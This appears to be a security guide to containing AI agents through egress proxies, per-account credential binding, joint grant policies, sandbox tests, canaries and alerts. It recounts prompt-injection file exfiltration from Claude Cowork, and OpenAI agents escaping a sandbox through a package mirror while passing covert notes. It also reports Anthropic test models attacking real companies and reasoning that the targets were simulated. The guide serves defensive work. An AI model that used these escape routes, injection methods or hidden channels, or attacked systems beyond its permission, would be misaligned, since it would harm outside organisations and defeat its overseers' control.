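In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, two days after its release. A document posing as a skill made Claude upload a loan estimate that contained parts of social security numbers. Claude never asked for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a similar attack also worked against Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better.

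*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described a version that worked in an ordinary claude.ai chat with no added tools. A link that filled in the user's prompt contained invisible text telling Claude to search earlier conversations for sensitive information. Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed the invisible text, but it was still working on the other issues, including the upload route, when Luz's employer, Oasis Security, last updated the page on 27 May.

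All three were demonstrations, and none of the researchers reported a real victim. But the demonstrations show that the problem affected several products and that fixing one way of delivering the instructions left the upload route open.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that Cowork's egress proxy let files out even though it had correctly checked their destination. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the sandbox access to every function available at that host.

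Anthropic added an intercepting proxy for requests to its API. Each Cowork virtual machine has its own session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so a request with an outsider's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses.

The proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers couldn't do the same check because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other API client. That is a good reason not to use the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also tell which machine sent a request, and it would be harder to bypass because code that gained root access in the virtual machine couldn't change it.

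A more cautious model does not remove the need for this check. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent AWS credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect them.

### Binding a destination to an account

The remedy is to let the sandbox use only the operator's account at each service. A proxy can do this by discarding every credential the sandbox supplies and adding the operator's own to approved requests. Replacing one header may not be enough, because many services also accept credentials elsewhere, such as in another header, a cookie or a URL parameter. The proxy has to remove the sandbox's credentials from all of these places and block login pages, where code could exchange an outsider's password for a new session.

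Some services can also enforce the restriction themselves. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a feature in which the customer's proxy adds a header that lists the permitted organisations. Anthropic then rejects any API key or login from another organisation with a 403 error. The feature is available to Enterprise customers and to organisations that use the API through Anthropic's Console. It would stop the uploads in the three disclosures if the customer's proxy handled the sandbox's traffic.

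GitHub has a similar feature, which became generally available in September 2025, according to GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025). It works only for companies that create and manage their employees' GitHub accounts. If the proxy adds the company's identifier to a request, GitHub refuses tokens that belong to outside users.

GitHub's documentation lists several gaps. The header has no effect on SSH, so the operator has to block both port 22 on `github.com` and the host `ssh.github.com`. Anonymous users can still read public repositories. For GitHub App installation tokens, the restriction blocks writes outside the company but not reads. It also doesn't limit requests to one repository, so the proxy still needs path rules.

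Cloudflare documents the same method for Slack, Dropbox and ChatGPT. If a service doesn't support it, the operator has to rely on the proxy's own credential rules or keep the service off the allowlist.

These restrictions depend on the proxy, which must decrypt traffic to add the header. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers its service for government agencies, says that a request without the header has no restriction. The restrictions therefore don't apply to traffic that avoids the proxy.

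The proxy must overwrite any copy of the header that the client sends. If it only adds a second copy, ordinary requests may still work, so nobody notices the mistake, but hostile code may be able to supply its own list. Anthropic suggests this test:

1. Set the proxy's list to an organisation the operator doesn't own.
2. Send a request that already contains the header with the operator's real organisation.
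3. Check for a 403 error, which means the proxy replaced the header.

A 400 error means that both headers reached Anthropic, and a 200 response means that Anthropic received only the client's version.

### Transitive reach

Restricting accounts limits what the sandbox can do at a permitted service, but the operator also has to consider which other machines that service can contact. The transitive reach of a sandbox is everything it may contact, plus everything that can be reached by any service it can cause to act on its behalf.

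Let A be the set of services that the sandbox may contact. For each service v, let T(v) be the destinations that a caller can make v contact. The transitive reach R is the smallest set that satisfies two conditions:

- R contains every service in A.
- If v is in R, then R also contains every destination in T(v).

Suppose the bug-fix sandbox may contact three services. Each line shows what the service on the left can contact on a caller's behalf:

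```
model API       -> nothing
storage broker  -> test-data bucket
package mirror  -> the whole internet
```

The sandbox's transitive reach, R, starts with the three services on the allowlist. The storage broker adds the bucket, and the package mirror adds the whole internet, including an attacker's server. Further restricting the services other than the mirror wouldn't change that.

If the operator limits the mirror to the npm registry, R contains five destinations: the three services, the bucket and the registry. The registry is multi-tenant, so the mirror should also block package publishing.

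The set T(v) depends on what the operator assumes about the service. A package mirror should only download packages, but a flaw may let callers fetch any address. Hostile code that takes over the mirror completely can contact everything the mirror's network permits. Operators should assume a complete takeover for software that processes requests from hostile code. T(v) is then an upper limit on what that code can reach through the service, though an attack may still fail.

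Ordinary features of an allowed service can also let an agent reach other sites. A model API may offer a tool that fetches web pages, which is why it matters that Cowork's proxy blocks certain headers. A push to a code host may start an automated job with internet access. In the July 2026 incident, one of OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service to send requests to other sites and recovered the responses from the image. Lampson's transitivity rule applies to all such services.

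### How agents left OpenAI's research sandbox

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container. The workloads involved in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access. They downloaded software through internal mirrors, including a package service that ran JFrog's Artifactory and could reach the internet. Many workloads shared a credential for that service, which allowed them to write to it as well as download from it.

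According to OpenAI, the first signs of trouble came during training in May 2026. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access. It tried to make the package service fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the service. A few days later, other agents began to leave notes there for one another. The shared credential already allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

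By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that gave them internet access through the package service. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used the shared credential and another flaw to become administrators of the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights this decision, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

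The agents' activity made the service fail on 4 July. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs closed the known holes but left agents with access to a complex service that could reach the internet. On 8 July, agents got out through a different flaw. They also started a new message board, writing the notes in directory names instead of files.

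On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. The rule against direct connections didn't limit what the sandbox could reach through services it was allowed to contact.

GitLab wrote on 12 August that an agent had escaped in about an hour. OpenAI's report, published two weeks later, makes the agents' speed less alarming but the response more worrying, because the defenders had about two months of warning signs. Earlier agents were already using the message board and reaching the internet while OpenAI was training the model that did most of the work.

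The service also connected sandboxes that should have been separate. One workload replaced a trusted container image in the service's cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the image, but the shared cache could have spread hostile code to many sandboxes at once.

### Making a package mirror safer

A package mirror lets a project install packages without contacting public registries directly. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet when a client requests it, which gives the sandbox some influence over the mirror's outgoing requests. Go packages are a particular risk because their names usually begin with the address of the server that hosts them, so a request for one may make the mirror contact a server that the client chose.

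GitLab makes four recommendations:

- Block the mirror's administration, configuration and token-refresh functions for clients that only need to download packages.
- Limit the mirror's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor the mirror for unusual behaviour, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any attempt to use an administration function.
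- Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

The limit on outgoing connections would probably have helped most in OpenAI's case. Even an agent with full control of the Artifactory program couldn't have reached Hugging Face, provided the limit was on a firewall that the program couldn't change. Blocking the token-refresh function would have prevented agents from becoming administrators the way they did in June.

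Monitoring is less certain to help. OpenAI's tools raised an alert on 27 June, but the run continued. An alert about a sandbox boundary should therefore stop the job automatically, or at least a person should have to justify letting it continue.

GitLab's list doesn't cover the shared credential. Each workload should have its own download-only credential, which would have prevented the first message board and made misuse easier to trace. The mirror should also keep no record that other sandboxes can read, such as a list of recent requests, because agents could use it to exchange messages.

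The operator can reduce the risk further by filling the mirror before the job starts and then disconnecting it from the internet. Code in the sandbox can still attack the mirror, but it can no longer reach the outside registries through it. For the bug-fix job, the lock file already lists the packages to download. If the fix needs a new dependency, a trusted program outside the sandbox can fetch it after a check.

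### OpenAI's later controls

OpenAI's first response, on 20 July, was much stricter than its earlier repairs. It required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment and initially denied all outbound network access. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment.

OpenAI has since described a longer-term design in which untrusted or high-risk model code has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Two independent layers of network controls restrict that code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so a mistake in one shouldn't be enough to let traffic out. Workloads and compromised services must not be able to change these controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach.

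The rules for high-risk workloads now prohibit direct and transitive internet access, except through a cached internet service for jobs that need it. When an agent requests a page from a cache that returns only stored pages, nothing is sent outside. If the cache fetches live pages instead, the requested URL can carry data out, as described above. OpenAI permits live fetching only for other research workloads, after reviewing each case.

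This design addresses the weakness that the agents exploited. The Stack reports that on 1 July, a week before the July escape, an OpenAI engineer publicly argued for microVMs over containers. MicroVMs wouldn't have closed the package service's route to the internet, so the restrictions on shared services matter more here.

OpenAI's report describes what the company has changed and plans to change, and is not an independent test. The DNS leak in September happened after OpenAI published the report, although the affected training run may not have had all the new controls.

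### Whether such evaluations need physical separation

Some security experts argue that OpenAI should have run these tests on machines with no internet connection. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos calls for an environment that is "completely air-gapped away from the internet". An air-gapped network has no physical or wireless link to outside networks.

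Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that agents didn't need access to a caching proxy to get packages. They could have asked people or other agents outside the sandbox to place the packages in a read-only location. He also suggested a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

The argument is strong for this kind of evaluation. OpenAI was measuring the models' ability to attack computer systems and had turned off safeguards to do so. The agents found flaws that the defenders didn't know about, so a barrier made only of software could fail in ways nobody had tested. The evaluation also had a fixed set of 898 tasks, so it should be possible to collect most of the required software beforehand.

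OpenAI used the package service because some workloads needed packages or web access, and separate mirrors made downloads more reliable. Keirstead's proposal can supply packages if someone can predict which ones will be needed or answer requests quickly. It is less practical for training runs with many different tasks, where agents may need thousands of unexpected packages. Work that depends on live web pages can't run behind an air gap.

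Missing material can also make agents more likely to test the sandbox's limits. The May incidents began when agents couldn't get files that their tasks required. In the later evaluation, 198 of the tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator who removes internet access should therefore supply the necessary files and remove tasks that can't be completed offline.

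Physically separating a test network doesn't protect the systems inside it. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's internal infrastructure, including a Kubernetes cluster, so a separated test network shouldn't contain production systems or their credentials. The operator still has to bring software in and take results out. A data diode carries data in only one direction, so the other direction needs a controlled transfer, such as one that uses a fixed format for test scores and a trusted machine to check each file.

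The extra work of an air gap is justified for evaluations that test a highly capable model's ability to attack systems. But the bug-fix agent calls a hosted model and pushes code to an outside service, so an air gap would prevent it from doing its job. Its operator can instead download the packages in advance, bind each remaining service to one account and limit what those services can contact.

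## Writing and testing one policy for secrets and egress

Operators usually configure a sandbox's secrets and its network rules separately. The secrets may be in a cloud console and the permitted hosts in a proxy's settings, with a different team responsible for each. Each list can look reasonable on its own even when the two together let hostile code do something nobody intended.

### How separate settings drift apart

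Suppose the team behind the bug-fix job tries an error-reporting service. One engineer gives the sandbox an API key, and another adds the service's host to the allowlist. Later the team drops the service and deletes the key, but nobody tells the person who maintains the allowlist. The host stays on the list, so hostile code can still upload the source code to an outsider's account with that service.

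The credentials can also change while the network rules stay the same. If a developer replaces the agent's one-repository token with a personal token to get past an error, the list of hosts doesn't change, so nobody reviews the new token. The agent can now open every repository the developer can.

Separate lists of hosts and credentials also permit more combinations than the job needs. Four of each make 16 possible pairs, and the job uses only four. Most of the other 12 wouldn't work as logins, but sending the repository token to the wrong host still discloses it.

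Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains the purpose of each layer of protection so that people can add a permitted host or change the list of readable files without breaking what the other layers enforce. That helps only if they read the explanation first. Writing one policy and having software generate every setting from it is more dependable.

### A joint rule

A joint policy consists of grants. Each grant permits one workload, for one task, to perform certain operations at one destination and account, with one credential, until a set time. The sandbox's controls refuse everything else. The grant that lets the bug-fix tests read their data could look like this:

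```
workload:     sandbox for job 482, agent-run phase
task:         fix the rounding error in example-co/shop
operations:   list and read objects
destination:  S3, bucket shop-test-data
account:      example-co's AWS account
credential:   temporary role credentials for job 482
until:        14:15
```

If G is the set of grants, the rule for a request r is:

permitted(r) ⇔ some grant g in G matches r in every field

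All the fields in a request have to match the same grant, so a request that combines the destination of one grant with the credential of another fails. If a destination needs no credential, the credential field in its grant should be set to "none", and the proxy should remove any credential that the sandbox supplies.

This also covers credentials that the agent finds by accident. In an example from Apache Magpie's guide, a user asks an agent to set up GitHub access, and the agent reads a password from `~/.netrc` to save the user a step. No grant includes that password, so the proxy discards it.

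Checking every field takes several components. The issuer identifies the workload and its task, and the proxy checks the operation, destination and account. A firewall forces traffic through the proxy, while the service enforces the credential's own scope and expiry. The program that generates their settings should stop with an error if a component can't enforce a field assigned to it. For example, a proxy that reads only host names can't check accounts, and the operator needs to know that before the job starts.

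### The policy for the bug-fix job

The job starts at 13:00 and has three phases. Before it starts, a trusted program copies the bug report into the sandbox, so the agent needs no connection to the issue tracker.

| Phase | Destination and account | Operations | Credential | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Code host, `example-co/shop` | Fetch one commit | Read-only token, in the proxy | 13:15 |
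| Setup | Package mirror | Download the packages in the lock file | Download-only token for this job, in the proxy | 13:15 |
| Agent run | Model API, example-co's account | Call one model, up to $20 | API key, in the proxy | 14:15 |
| Agent run | S3, bucket `shop-test-data` | List and read | Temporary role credentials, in the sandbox | 14:15 |
| Teardown | Code host, `example-co/shop` | Push to `fix-482` and open one pull request | Repository token, in a broker | 14:30 |

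Everything else fails, including direct connections, DNS queries, IPv6, the metadata service, private addresses and the host's control sockets.

During setup, the package manager downloads the packages with their installation commands disabled. The platform then blocks network access and runs those commands. The lock file comes from a trusted copy of the repository and contains a hash of each package, so the package manager can detect a changed download.

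During the agent run, the proxy permits only the model API's path for generating text, and refuses requests that turn on the provider's web tools. The only real credentials in the sandbox are those for the bucket, which are there because AWS's library needs them to sign requests. A condition on their role also makes AWS refuse requests signed with them from outside the operator's network. If the test data is small enough to copy into the sandbox during setup, the operator can remove the role's access to the bucket.

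Teardown begins when the agent finishes or the deadline passes:

1. The issuer stops granting credentials for the job.
2. A trusted program copies the commits out as data, without running Git in the agent's directory.
3. The platform destroys the sandbox and its disk, and the issuer revokes the bucket credentials.
4. The broker checks which files changed, pushes the commits and opens the pull request.

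The push may start automated tests on the code host, which would run the agent's code outside this policy, often with internet access. The operator should hold these tests until a person has read the changes, or run them in a sandbox with equally strict rules.

### Four failures under this policy

#### A malicious package

A package's installation commands run while the sandbox has no network and no credentials. Its code runs again during the tests, when it can read the source code, test data and bucket credentials. It can't send any of this to an attacker's server, because the proxy forwards only model calls and read requests to one bucket.

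The package can still spend the rest of the $20 budget. It can also put a backdoor in the fix or hide data in the commits, and the broker will push these changes if they are in permitted files. A reviewer may miss them. Anyone with access to the private repository could then recover the hidden data.

#### An injected instruction

If the bug report tells the agent to copy a file from another repository or send the test data to a website, the request fails because no grant covers that repository or website.

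The agent could still follow an instruction in the bug report to put customer records from the test data in the pull request's description. This matters most if the person who wrote the report can also read the repository, as a contractor might. A fixed template for the description would leave less room for such data, and replacing the customer records in the tests with invented ones would remove the most sensitive data.

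#### A stolen token

If the bucket credentials leave the sandbox in a commit, an outsider who finds them in the repository can't use them to write to the bucket or read any other bucket. AWS also refuses them outside the operator's network, and they expire by 14:15, before the broker pushes the commit.

If the operator had left out the network condition and the credentials had leaked by a faster route, the thief could have read the test data for up to an hour. Revoking the credentials can shorten that time but can't recover data the thief has already copied.

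#### A compromised package mirror

An attacker who controls the mirror can change a package, but the changed package won't match its hash in the lock file. The hash doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the team added it, or if someone updated the lock file from the compromised mirror.

The attacker could also send a response that exploits a flaw in the package manager. Code that took over the setup phase this way would find no credentials in the sandbox, but it could change the source files or installed packages before the agent starts, or send the source code to the mirror. A firewall that lets the mirror connect only to the npm registry would make it harder to send the source code any further, though the attacker might still publish it to the registry as a package if the firewall allows uploads as well as downloads.

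### Rules that tighten during the job

The policy so far changes only between phases. Some operators also want permissions to shrink when the agent reads something risky.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an outsider's instructions to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

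Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, Meta calls for human supervision or another reliable check.

The Rule of Two covers damage as well as leaks, because its third property includes making changes. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports and pushes to a public repository has no private data to leak, but an injected instruction could make it push a backdoor.

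The bug-fix job has all three properties. The policy partly separates them. While the agent reads the bug report and the private code, it can contact only the operator's own accounts, and the broker publishes the result after the agent has stopped. The outsider can still influence the commits, so a person has to review them.

A job that also needs public documentation could use a rule that tightens partway through. The agent starts with access to a few documentation sites but no private data. When it asks for the test data, the proxy blocks those sites before the issuer provides the bucket credentials. The sites stay blocked until the sandbox is destroyed, because the code inside could have saved a copy of the data anywhere. Blocking the sites first is more reliable than trying to detect what the agent has read.

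#### Permissions that depend on context

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a general version of this for a security layer between agents and the operating system. An agent's effective permissions are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Suppose the developer's set contains reading documentation, reading the bucket and pushing, and the operator's set contains the same permissions except pushing. Once the agent has private data, the context permits only reading the bucket, so the agent can do nothing else. A mistake in one set can't add a permission that another set lacks.

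Before each tool runs, AgentKernel computes a list of the file paths, network destinations and DNS queries that the tool may use. It loads the list into the Linux kernel, which applies it to the tool and every process the tool starts. If a process breaks the rules, AgentKernel pauses it.

#### The usability objection

A coding agent reads untrusted text almost immediately, for example in a dependency's documentation. If permissions depend on the riskiest thing in the session, the strictest rules soon apply to everything. Zou and colleagues make this objection themselves, using the example of a session that contains a private email and an excerpt from a public web page. A single label for that session would have to be both "untrusted" and "secret", which they consider unusable.

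AgentKernel instead labels each item in the agent's memory according to the text that supports it, so a harmless user preference stays usable after the agent reads a web page. However, an attacker may be able to write text that blurs the boundary between sources, giving an item a safer label than it should have.

Item-level labels work better for an agent's memory than for a sandbox that runs code, because a malicious package can read every file its process can open, whatever label the contents have in the agent's memory. For the bug-fix job, a single state for the whole sandbox is safer, and it should cause little trouble because the job needs no open web access.

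The available measurements cover the alternatives better than they cover these rules. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which makes human supervision a weak check if prompts are frequent. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces many of those prompts with a classifier, misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Sophos, a security company, notes that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM, two designs that limit how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. It recommends controls outside the model in the meantime.

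### Anthropic's untested boundary

A written policy helps only if the machines enforce it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when nobody checked whether they did.

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. They ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither company noticed.

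Anthropic searched 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI, the public registry. During the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, whose credentials Claude stole and used.
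- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't detected the intrusions.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed, so an open connection of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

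The later assessment also corrected the July account, in which Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

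These rates come from models that Anthropic had told to attack systems and had stripped of their usual cyber safeguards, so they don't predict how a coding agent would behave. The network failure applies more broadly. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't need to break out of anything, and trying to open one outside web page before the first run would have revealed the problem. Anthropic lists carefully validating every internet path among the measures that could have helped.

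Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to block all connections by default except those to the model's API, to keep API keys outside the environment, and to verify both measures before every evaluation. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying that it has no internet access. This instruction is worth including, but only the network controls can enforce it.

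### Tests to run inside the sandbox

The operator should test the policy from a shell in the sandbox the agent will use, with the same user account and settings. The rules differ between phases, so the operator should test each phase separately.

| Test | Passing result in the agent-run phase |
|---|---|
| List the names of environment variables and every readable file in the usual credential locations | Only the job's bucket credentials and the canary described below |
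| Request the metadata service over IPv4 and IPv6, directly and through the proxy | No credentials or other data |
| Contact an unlisted host by name and by IP address, over TCP and UDP | Every attempt fails |
| Look up a new, random name under a domain the operator owns | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Call the model API with a key from a second account that the operator owns | The proxy discards the key or refuses the request |
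| Write a harmless file to the test bucket | AWS or the proxy refuses |
| Look for control sockets and services on the host's local address | None is available |
| Stop the proxy and repeat a request that normally works | The request fails |
| Use the bucket credentials after teardown | AWS refuses |

In the DNS test, the operator has to check the receiving server's log as well as the result inside the sandbox, because a query can get out even when the sandbox reports an error. In BeyondTrust's test of AgentCore, the connection failed but the query still reached the researchers' server.

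Each test also needs a control. The operator should confirm that the forbidden connection works from an ordinary machine. Otherwise the test could pass because the outside server was down. The operator should also check that requests the policy permits succeed, since a sandbox with a broken network would pass most of the tests in the table.

The file test should use both the agent's built-in file tool and a script, because different rules may apply to them. The list should contain only names and paths, because printing the values would copy the secrets into the test log.

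To test whether the sandbox fails closed, the operator should stop the proxy once before the job starts and once while it is running. In the first test, the platform should refuse to start the sandbox. In the second, every outside request should fail, and the agent's software shouldn't retry with a direct connection or a real key.

Most of these tests take seconds, so the platform can run them before every job and block the job if one fails. The proxy and canary tests disrupt work or set off alarms, so they can run on a schedule and after every change to the image, policy or platform.

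#### Planting a canary credential

A canary credential is a key that no legitimate program uses, so any use of it is a sign of trouble. For the bug-fix job, the operator could create an AWS key with no permissions and put it where malicious code is likely to look. The operator should then get an alert whenever AWS logs an attempt to use it.

The key should be in a separate named profile in `~/.aws/credentials`. If it were in the default profile, AWS's library might use it for the tests and cause a false alarm.

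The operator can test the canary in two ways. Sending it from the sandbox to an unlisted test server should fail and trigger an alert from the proxy. Using its key from an outside machine should trigger an alert from AWS's logs, and the operator should time how long that alert takes to arrive. A canary reveals only some thefts, because hostile code may ignore the file or take it without using the key.

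A canary can also be a piece of text. Anthropic used one after an internal exercise in which a malicious prompt had made Claude send out AWS credentials. Staff shared the prompt on Slack, then realised some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a unique string to the thread so they would notice if an agent read it.

#### Letting the model look for gaps

A fixed list covers only the gaps its author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision. Evaluators should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

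Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that lack something they need may test the sandbox's limits, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Logs, alerts and revocation

Programs outside the sandbox should write the logs, so that hostile code can't edit them. For each request, the proxy can record the job, the grant, the destination and account, the operation, the amount of data and whether it allowed the request. It should identify credentials by label and never record their values.

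Logs of permitted requests have limited value. Anthropic points out that when a malicious document causes an agent to leak data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Logs of refused requests are more useful, because the bug-fix agent has no reason to contact the metadata service or an unlisted host.

Strong isolation can also hide activity from a company's usual security software. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their monitoring tools couldn't detect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A proxy outside the virtual machine can show network requests immediately, but not what happens to files inside.

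An alert should start an automatic response:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the canary | Stop the job, revoke its credentials and keep a copy of the disk |
| The sandbox tries to reach the metadata service | Refuse, pause the job and notify a person |
| AWS records the job's credentials at an unexpected address | Revoke them and stop the job |
| The proxy can't write its log | Refuse all requests until it can |

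A rule that pauses a job after one refused request may cause false alarms, since AWS's library sometimes contacts the metadata service by itself. The operator can turn that lookup off in the library's settings, which makes any remaining attempt more suspicious.

Anthropic has built a classifier for its own evaluations that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests against the earlier incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. A network alert doesn't have this weakness, since it depends on what the code contacted and not on the model's explanation.

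Anthropic can revoke a Cowork machine's session token without affecting the user's own login, and an operator should be able to revoke a job's credentials separately in the same way. The operator should practise this by using the canary to trigger an alert and measuring the time until the job's real credentials stop working. If the alert takes two minutes and revocation takes another three, a thief has five minutes, enough to copy a small storage bucket.

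### Comparing the published guidance

NVIDIA divides its recommendations into three mandatory controls and six recommended ones.

| Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Block network access to arbitrary sites | Block reads outside the workspace |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts |
| Block changes to agent configuration files everywhere | Give the sandbox its own kernel |
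| | Ask again each time an action would break the isolation rules |
| | Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent |
| | Clear out old code and secrets from sandboxes |

The mandatory write controls also stop an attacker from editing `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` to redirect sensitive data to another address. The bug-fix policy goes further by requiring secret injection wherever it works and restricting the account at each destination. It also refuses unlisted connections, while NVIDIA would let a person approve them one at a time.

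*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) scores products on seven layers, including the network and credentials. Its central measure is strength, which is how hard a control is to bypass. The examples below come from the scoring rules in aliathiullah's guide in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. The one exception is the credential example at strength 1, which is the taxonomy's score for E2B, a hosted sandbox service.

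| Strength | Meaning | Network example | Credential example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network | All credentials visible |
| 1 | Code in the sandbox can ignore it | Proxy variables | Keys in environment variables |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, but the operator can change it | Intercepting proxy with forced traffic | Filtered environment variables |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it for the whole session | Packet filter | Placeholders |
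| 4 | The resource isn't in the sandbox | No network device | Credential-injecting proxy |

The scale supports the taxonomy's warning that a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials gives a false sense of security.

A high score can still overstate how well a control protects. The scoring rules give short-lived session tokens a 4, although code in the sandbox can read and copy them. The rules also cap any control with an escape hatch at 1. The taxonomy nevertheless gives Claude Code's network control a 3, even though Claude Code can by default retry a command outside its sandbox if the user approves.

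TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Claude Cowork would probably have met that standard in January 2026, when researchers got files out of it through Anthropic's own API. Strength scores measure whether code can bypass a filter, not whether the permitted destination is safe.

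The article also notes that the taxonomy doesn't score responses to a containment failure, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials, and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The drills described above cover both gaps.

NIST, the American standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, offer broader guidance. According to TechRadar, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation governs risk. OWASP's Agentic AI Top 10 and its Agent Security Cheat Sheet list threats and ways to reduce them. An operator could use the framework to decide who owns the policy and the OWASP lists to find threats the policy misses, but neither provides a test that a particular sandbox can pass or fail.

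These sources also rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Source | Basis |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's controls | The experience of its own red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses |
| The taxonomy's scores | Mostly product documentation, according to TechRadar, although the project includes a probe for testing real sandboxes |
| NIST's framework and OWASP's lists | General guidance, not sandbox tests |
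| The Rule of Two | An argument about which properties are dangerous together |
| AgentKernel | An argument from its design, with formal proofs left for later work |
| Anthropic's live monitors | Tests on the recorded incidents and simulated versions of them |

None of this is an experiment comparing a joint policy with separate settings. The closest tests examine individual controls. For example, SandboxEscapeBench tests container weaknesses.

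Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose agents and found that several of the agents' protections failed, even against attackers with modest abilities. The agents included IronClaw, whose main goal is security, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. In all four, the code that handled untrusted input had the same privileges as the code that controlled access to files. The study didn't cover coding agents, but it gives operators good reason to test a sandbox themselves before relying on its documentation.
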